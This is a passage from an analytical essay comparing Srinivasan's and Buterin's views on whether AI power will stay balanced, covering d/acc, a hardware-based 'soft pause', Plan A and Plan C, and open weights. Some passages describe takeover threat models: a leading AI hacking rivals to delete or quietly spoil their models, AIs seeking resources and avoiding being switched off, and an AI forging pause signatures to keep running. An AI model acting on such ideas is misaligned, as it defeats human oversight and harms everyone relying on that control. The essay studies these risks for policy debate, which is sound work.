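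The physical limit is also weakening. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a robotics model from Skild that performed unfamiliar tasks after seeing video demonstrations. It scored 66% on the company's own measure, against 9% for a comparison model given instructions in words. The model is still far from being able to run a mine. But Srinivasan's April conversation also covered why physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones, and if they are, he can't count on a shortage of capable robots for long.

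The mathematical limit is sounder, though it gives less protection than he suggests. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially, a problem that greater intelligence doesn't remove. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days.

AI's recent success with fluids doesn't remove the limit that chaos puts on prediction either. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that this can happen with no outside force. These theorems show that the equations can break down in special circumstances, though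 they don't help anyone predict where a particular turbulent stream will go. But chaos limits everyone's predictions, including those of the people trying to stop an AI. Srinivasan himself said that one has to react to chaotic systems in real time, and a machine that thinks faster would be better at that.

In 2025 Srinivasan thought researchers might overcome these limits by combining AI's intuitive guesses with the strict logic of ordinary computers, and he called this an open research problem. The Navier–Stokes proofs combine the two, with AI finding an argument and a conventional program checking every step. In mathematics this has removed much of the human checking on which his practical limit depends, although someone still has to check that the computer has proved the right statement.

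### Why Buterin doubts the balance

Buterin gave his objections in November 2023, in the essay that launched d/acc, starting with his experience at Ethereum. Each computer that helps run Ethereum needs a program called a client. Several teams write clients so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the whole network. Ethereum's developers want no client to control more than half of the network. The leading client, Prysm, once had more than 70%, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked together to reduce it. Buterin concludes that a market left alone doesn't stay balanced.

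The effort worked, which is encouraging. But Ethereum's users all wanted a healthy network, and they gave up little by changing clients. A company that chose a weaker AI to keep the market balanced would lose business to competitors that didn't.

Buterin also observes that many markets are natural monopolies, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, denies that advanced AI is a natural monopoly and considers concentrated power the greatest risk. The evidence so far supports Naam, since several companies have stayed near the front in the three years since Buterin's essay.

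Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one faster, could end that competition. Buterin fears that the strongest AI would pull ahead very quickly. Once AIs were more powerful than people, he writes, no force could restore the balance.

A stable balance among superintelligent AIs wouldn't satisfy Buterin either, because people might have no power in it. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live long, comfortable lives while AIs called Minds run everything. Buterin considers these humans pets. He also doesn't expect people to stay in charge by giving orders. He compares a superintelligence under human command to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a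 release.

Srinivasan could reply that he expects a balance among people who use AI, not among AIs acting alone. That answer depends entirely on his fourth premise.

### How level the field is

Among the leading companies, Srinivasan's first two premises have held up well. Benaich describes a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic ahead on one broad index of ability and Google ahead in a ranking of the answers people prefer. But three American companies are not the "many factions" of Srinivasan's essay. To balance them, other countries and communities will have to rely mostly on open-weight models.

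In May 2026 Epoch AI found that those models had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap is larger in hacking, which matters most for a balance of power. Semafor reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

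Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought in July that the open-weight Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. But Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to always be catching up, and warns that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities they lack.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can also grow when both improve faster. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compared models on one index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 3.4 months after its release. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

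All these comparisons leave out models that the public can't use. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations in April 2026 and didn't offer the public a model of the same class until June. The real gap between the leading companies and everyone else is therefore larger than the published one. Withholding a model also slows distillation, because people without access can't copy its answers.

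Computing power is harder to share than weights. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, points out in *All Watched Over* (2026) that AI gets better by using ever larger data centres, whereas personal computers spread power by being small and cheap. He worries that concentration could be the "default path", though he thinks people can still choose another. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for AI's output appears to be growing much faster than capacity to supply it.

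Even if everybody has the same model, those with more hardware can still have an advantage. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof. If all of them ran throughout, someone with the same model but only enough hardware for one agent would have needed about a hundred years.

### Whose intelligence it is

In 2023 Labenz gave two counterexamples to the idea of amplified intelligence. The best chess players were once humans, then humans working with computers, and are now computers alone. In a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases, AI alone made better diagnoses than doctors using it. Srinivasan replied that a person still has to write the prompt and that people with larger vocabularies get better answers. He may have been right about most uses of AI at the time, but the doctors in the study were skilled users and still did worse than the AI alone.

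AI has since taken over more of the work. Benaich cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's measured work on developing models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that, of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March.

People set the goals in both companies, so Srinivasan is still right that humans direct AI. His claim that AI's results depend on the user's intelligence is much weaker. As individual skill matters less, the number of agents a person can afford to run matters more, which again favours whoever owns the data centres.

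### Can a short lead become permanent?

The close race in the AI market that Srinivasan described in 2025 is weak evidence about whether many AIs will survive. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argued in January 2026 that they probably will, points out that people who expect a single winner also expect a close race beforehand.

Millidge compares the leader's head start with the time a self-improving AI would need to double its ability. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both sides improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every four months, the leader will be twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader will be more than 100,000 times as capable. A single AI is likely to win only if the doubling time is much shorter than the head start.

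He thinks it will be fairly long. Training a new model takes three to six months, and chips and power stations can take longer to obtain. Developers also have to keep doubling their resources to get the same improvement. Benaich likewise says that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained self-improvement without human direction. Millidge's main reservation is that AI might learn to improve itself while running, without training a successor, which could be much faster.

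The leader would also need to disable its rivals before they caught up. Millidge considers hacking the quickest method, since an AI inside a competitor's computers could delete the competitor's models or quietly spoil their training. Gaining enough money or political power would probably take too long. If the leader failed, the others could join forces against it, as players of strategy games do when one of them gets too strong. Millidge's argument supports Srinivasan's conclusion, but also Buterin's point about Ethereum, because the balance survives only if the weaker parties cooperate to preserve it. However, those parties would be AIs, and they might have little reason to look after people.

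Millidge leans only weakly towards many AIs and doesn't assume that they would be good for humanity. AIs that spend resources on people could lose out to AIs that don't. But developers would have more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. Well-behaved AIs could also contain a dangerous one, as long as attack isn't much easier than defence, a condition that d/acc is an attempt to meet.

### Merging with AI

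Srinivasan and Buterin come closest to agreeing on the combination of humans and AI. Srinivasan thinks it already exists whenever someone types a prompt, which is why he doesn't expect AI to escape human control. Buterin thinks people will have to build it, because a superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than any human using a keyboard.

Buterin would start with tools that let a person step in throughout a task, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI improve a draft together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers. He expects that human feedback at every step would leave less of the high-level planning to AI, giving it fewer chances to act against human values. He also wants open-source developers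 who care about security to lead the work, since brain-computer interfaces could read and write people's thoughts.

Some readers of Buterin's essay objected that people should make sure their values will survive before connecting their brains to AI. Buterin acknowledges that the changes could be irreversible and could give the powerful a further advantage. Timing is also a problem, because brain implants need surgery and years of medical trials, while AI companies release better models every few months. If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably come before most people can merge with it.

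## How dangerous AI is, and who should restrain it

If people can't merge with AI in time, they could try to slow it down. Buterin is willing to do this, at least in an emergency. Srinivasan isn't, partly because he considers AI less dangerous than Buterin does and partly because he distrusts the people who would be in charge of slowing it.

### Why Buterin treats AI as a special case

In the 2023 essay that launched d/acc, Buterin called AI a new type of mind with a serious chance of surpassing human abilities and becoming the dominant species on Earth. He compared its rise with the moment when humans overtook the other apes. People often compare AI instead with inventions such as the printing press, which caused upheaval and then did far more good than harm. If Buterin is right, the history of technology is a poor guide to AI, because no earlier tool could plan against its owner.

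He also thought AI could do more damage than any other danger. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill billions of people, but some places would probably survive and could rebuild. A hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors, and Buterin doubted that even Mars would be safe. AIs with very different goals could all have a reason to take control, even without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Buterin admitted that the argument was speculative but pointed out that it had survived over a decade of scrutiny.

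He cited a 2022 survey for the probability, saying that machine-learning researchers saw a 5 to 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. The survey, by the research group AI Impacts, doesn't quite support that summary. The median answer was 5% for an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, and 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power through failure to control AI. The second figure therefore includes futures in which people survive. Only about one in six of the invited researchers took part, and they answered before ChatGPT came out.

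Buterin's case doesn't depend on the exact probability of human extinction. Even a 1% chance would justify expensive precautions, unless the precautions were comparably dangerous, as Srinivasan thinks they would be.

### Srinivasan's fear of "AI control"

In his 2025 essay, Srinivasan wrote that killer AI already exists in the form of drones, that every country is pursuing it, and that chatbots and image generators are the wrong thing to worry about. On this view, governments are building the most dangerous AI themselves. He thinks officials who talk about AI safety really want "AI control".

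Someone who believes this has good reason to reject licensing, because a regulator that decides who may build AI is unlikely to refuse its own country's army. The rules could leave the drones unrestricted while restricting the open-weight models that smaller countries and private groups depend on. The complaint behind the FDA-free zone applies here too. A regulator is blamed when it approves something harmful, but few people notice the good that a delayed product would have done.

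A worldwide pause should trouble Srinivasan even more than a national licence. His usual remedy for bad government is exit. A company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another, but it could not escape a pause that every country enforced.

Exit doesn't help against a hostile superintelligence either, since it would be just as dangerous in Kazakhstan as in California. Drones also undermine Srinivasan's reassurance that AI has too few machines to act through, because that shortage won't last if every country is building armed machines that software can steer.

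### Liability first, then a soft pause

Buterin shares much of this fear of governments. His 2023 essay has a heading, "the sky is near, the emperor is everywhere", that reverses a Chinese saying that a distant emperor can do little to his subjects. That year he ran nine polls on Twitter, asking whether people would rather let a particular group monopolize advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The groups included companies, governments and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin's followers are not a representative sample, but the polls show that distrust of concentrated power can be a reason to slow AI down as well as to leave it alone.

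By January 2025, Buterin thought AI might match human abilities within about three years and become superintelligent three years after that. In an essay looking back on the first year of d/acc, he argued that speeding up good technology might no longer be enough and proposed two kinds of restraint.

Buterin would start with legal liability. Making users liable for the harm they do with AI would encourage developers to build tools that keep a person in charge. The law could also hold developers and the companies that deploy AI responsible. More unusually, he suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a catastrophe. Laboratories and data centres would then have a strong financial reason to improve their security, whoever had built the AI.

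Liability lets people build what they like without a licence, so Srinivasan should find it easier to accept than a regulator. But it can't deal with human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and it works only if the defendant can pay. A company facing a small chance of causing a trillion dollars' worth of damage may worry only about the amount it could lose.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add what he called a soft pause. It would work like this:

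1. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip. Consumer devices such as laptops would be exempt.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies would each publish a digital signature. At least one of them would have no military ties.
3. The hardware would keep running only if it received all three signatures.
4. In an emergency, the bodies would stop signing, and the hardware would shut down within about a week.

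The soft pause was meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Buterin argued that a year of urgent preparation could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, took 88 hours. If the work slowed in proportion to the hardware, it would have taken about five weeks after a 90% cut and about a year after a 99% cut. AI research would continue, but people would have much more time to react to it.

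Buterin wanted the pause to apply to everyone at once. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies couldn't keep a friendly company or army running without keeping its rivals running too. He thought a pause that relied on legal orders would soon exempt the military. This is very close to Srinivasan's suspicion of regulators, and Buterin's answer is to build hardware that makes exceptions impossible. He also criticized a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead and then press China into an agreement. If anyone had to accept limits, Buterin wrote, everyone should accept them on an equal footing.

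### The power to switch it off

Srinivasan's premises suggest the objection that a worldwide off switch is itself a central power. Buterin's design prevents the three bodies from playing favourites, but it makes the switch easy to use. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, or demand something in return for signing. Refusing would also hurt that body's own supporters, which might discourage it, though perhaps not if they used little AI. Requiring only two signatures would remove the single veto, but a pause would then need two bodies to agree.

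Cheating could also concentrate power. After a 99% cut, a country that had secretly kept 1% of the world's original computing power would have as much as everyone else combined. Buterin proposed random inspections, which would have to be very thorough. The chips that companies already own are another problem because they lack the trusted module.

The soft pause also relies on cryptography just when AI is most likely to threaten it. An AI that learned to forge the signatures could keep its own machines running. After the discoveries of 2026, the designers would be wise to use signatures based on hash functions, which don't depend on elliptic curves or lattices. They would also have to protect the trusted chip against physical tampering by owners with billions of dollars at stake.

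Plan A, a proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, would restrain AI by treaty. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. Every chip would go to a secure data centre that both countries could audit. The agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. China would have a reason to sign because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

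Plan A deals with existing chips better than the soft pause, and inspectors could respond to a problem without shutting everything down. But the plan would put two governments in charge of the world's AI, which is what Srinivasan fears. Buterin's three international bodies would be less powerful, since they could only stop the machines, not decide who used them.

### Buterin against "Plan C"

Alexander prefers a pause that everyone agrees to. His autumn 2026 post *Against SURA* discusses what safety-minded people should do if they can't get one. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign at once and explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander opposed it because he wanted to keep open an alternative called Plan C.

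Buterin replied to Alexander on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In Plan C, as he describes it, companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one AI safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for winning the AI race. Although Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, supporters of both believe they are the good guys and conclude that they must build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. But every faction can reason this way. Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own writing of the 2010s, which urged people to prefer "asymmetric weapons", meaning methods that work better for people who are right. Careful argument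 is one, because it is easier to prove something true than something false. Violence works just as well for bad people, and so does a lead in AI, which gives power to whoever has it.

He also argues that both sides in a conflict often have good reasons to think they are right, and that both can end up worse off if neither shows the other mercy. He blames the change in Alexander's thinking on a wider shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, from building large coalitions to relying on small ones.

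The essay begins with two views of where AI is going, and Plan C looks bad under both. Some people expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution without replacing humans entirely. In that case, Buterin writes, the natural instinct is to share it with all humanity, so that a small group in one country can't decide who gets the benefits. Others think superintelligence could be powerful enough to destroy the world in less than three years. The natural reaction to them is to ask why anyone who believes this is still building it. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his argument and says that anyone more confident than that about the future is "totally crazy".

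Several companies following Plan C could also end up racing one another. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warns that each might see faster development or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. The pressure to stay ahead would reward companies for keeping secrets and trusting fewer and fewer people.

Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says that Anthropic's real strategy is similar to this plan and expects the company's lead to give it less than a month for safety research. If so, the careful companies would have only a few weeks to solve a problem for which Buterin's soft pause would allow a year or two.

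A much longer lead would create the opposite problem. Buterin told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that even a small lead keeps widening if AI grows faster than exponentially, and that a sudden breakthrough could let the leading company take over. Plan C would then depend on that company being willing to give up its power.

### Alexander's reply and the choice facing employees

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on Twitter. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he sees no reason for the better side to surrender if it tries to make a deal and can't. Similarly, he votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian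 army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate the debate there.

Pace answers with different analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and another group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a worse country is already doing so. In the last, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than its competitor's.

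Pace's analogies fit the danger better. Ukraine's army wouldn't kill everyone by winning, whereas an AI company with the best intentions might do so by accident. But the Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to arrest both groups, and the world has no such government for AI. An employee who resigns can stop at most one company.

The answer therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one does and 20% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful company's best staff resign, and this raises the careless company's chance of winning to 70%, the risk rises to 17%. To offset this, their warnings would need about a 24% chance of bringing about a pause that halves the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) would presumably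 put that chance much higher, since he thinks that resigning and raising the alarm "obviously works" (*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). He also notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, so their practical differences are smaller than they seem.

This calculation assumes that the only options are resigning and racing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company stop trying to make its AI more capable and move the staff to safety research and products. If other companies didn't follow, it could start again. Such a pause would set the company back far less than giving up altogether, and the company could begin it without first negotiating a definition of "pause" with its rivals. The weak point is the decision to restart. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was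 influencing anyone, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

EconoTimes reports that Buterin also mentions moving to work devoted entirely to social benefit, or quietly leaving the field with dignity, as alternatives to public resignation.

### Open weights, or weights that nobody holds alone

Buterin sympathizes with open-weight laboratories, including those in China, out of the same distrust of small coalitions. He finds it hard to take seriously the accusation that some of these laboratories are "distillation attackers". According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. He also points out that plans to share the wealth from AI mostly cover the citizens of one country. People elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to that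 wealth, but they can download an open-weight model without asking permission.

This brings him close to Srinivasan, but it partly conflicts with his own case for defence. An open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations, those organizations had time to find flaws in their software before most attackers had a comparable tool. This protected only the organizations Anthropic chose, which is essentially Buterin's objection to it. But a hospital that takes months to update its software might still be safer under that arrangement. A soft pause would shut down the data centres running an open-weight model but not the copies on people's own computers.

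Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of a model's weights. In the last part of the essay, he considers how he would approach AI safety if he were more opposed to open weights and more "ASI-pilled", meaning more convinced that artificial superintelligence is coming soon. The sandbox most likely belongs to that part, in which case he would recommend it to people more worried than he is, but still prefers open weights himself.

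A model can't produce an answer without its weights. If three countries each held a third of them, none could run or steal the model alone, and any of them could stop it by refusing to take part. This applies the soft pause's three-signature rule to a single model, and it has the same drawback that one country could refuse to take part until the others met its demands. If data took a fifth of a second to pass through all three countries, the model could write only about five word fragments a second in any one conversation, though it could handle many conversations at once. Somebody worried about a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people might welcome the delay. But this arrangement would restrain only the model whose weights were split, so the countries would still need an agreement to stop anyone from building a faster one elsewhere.
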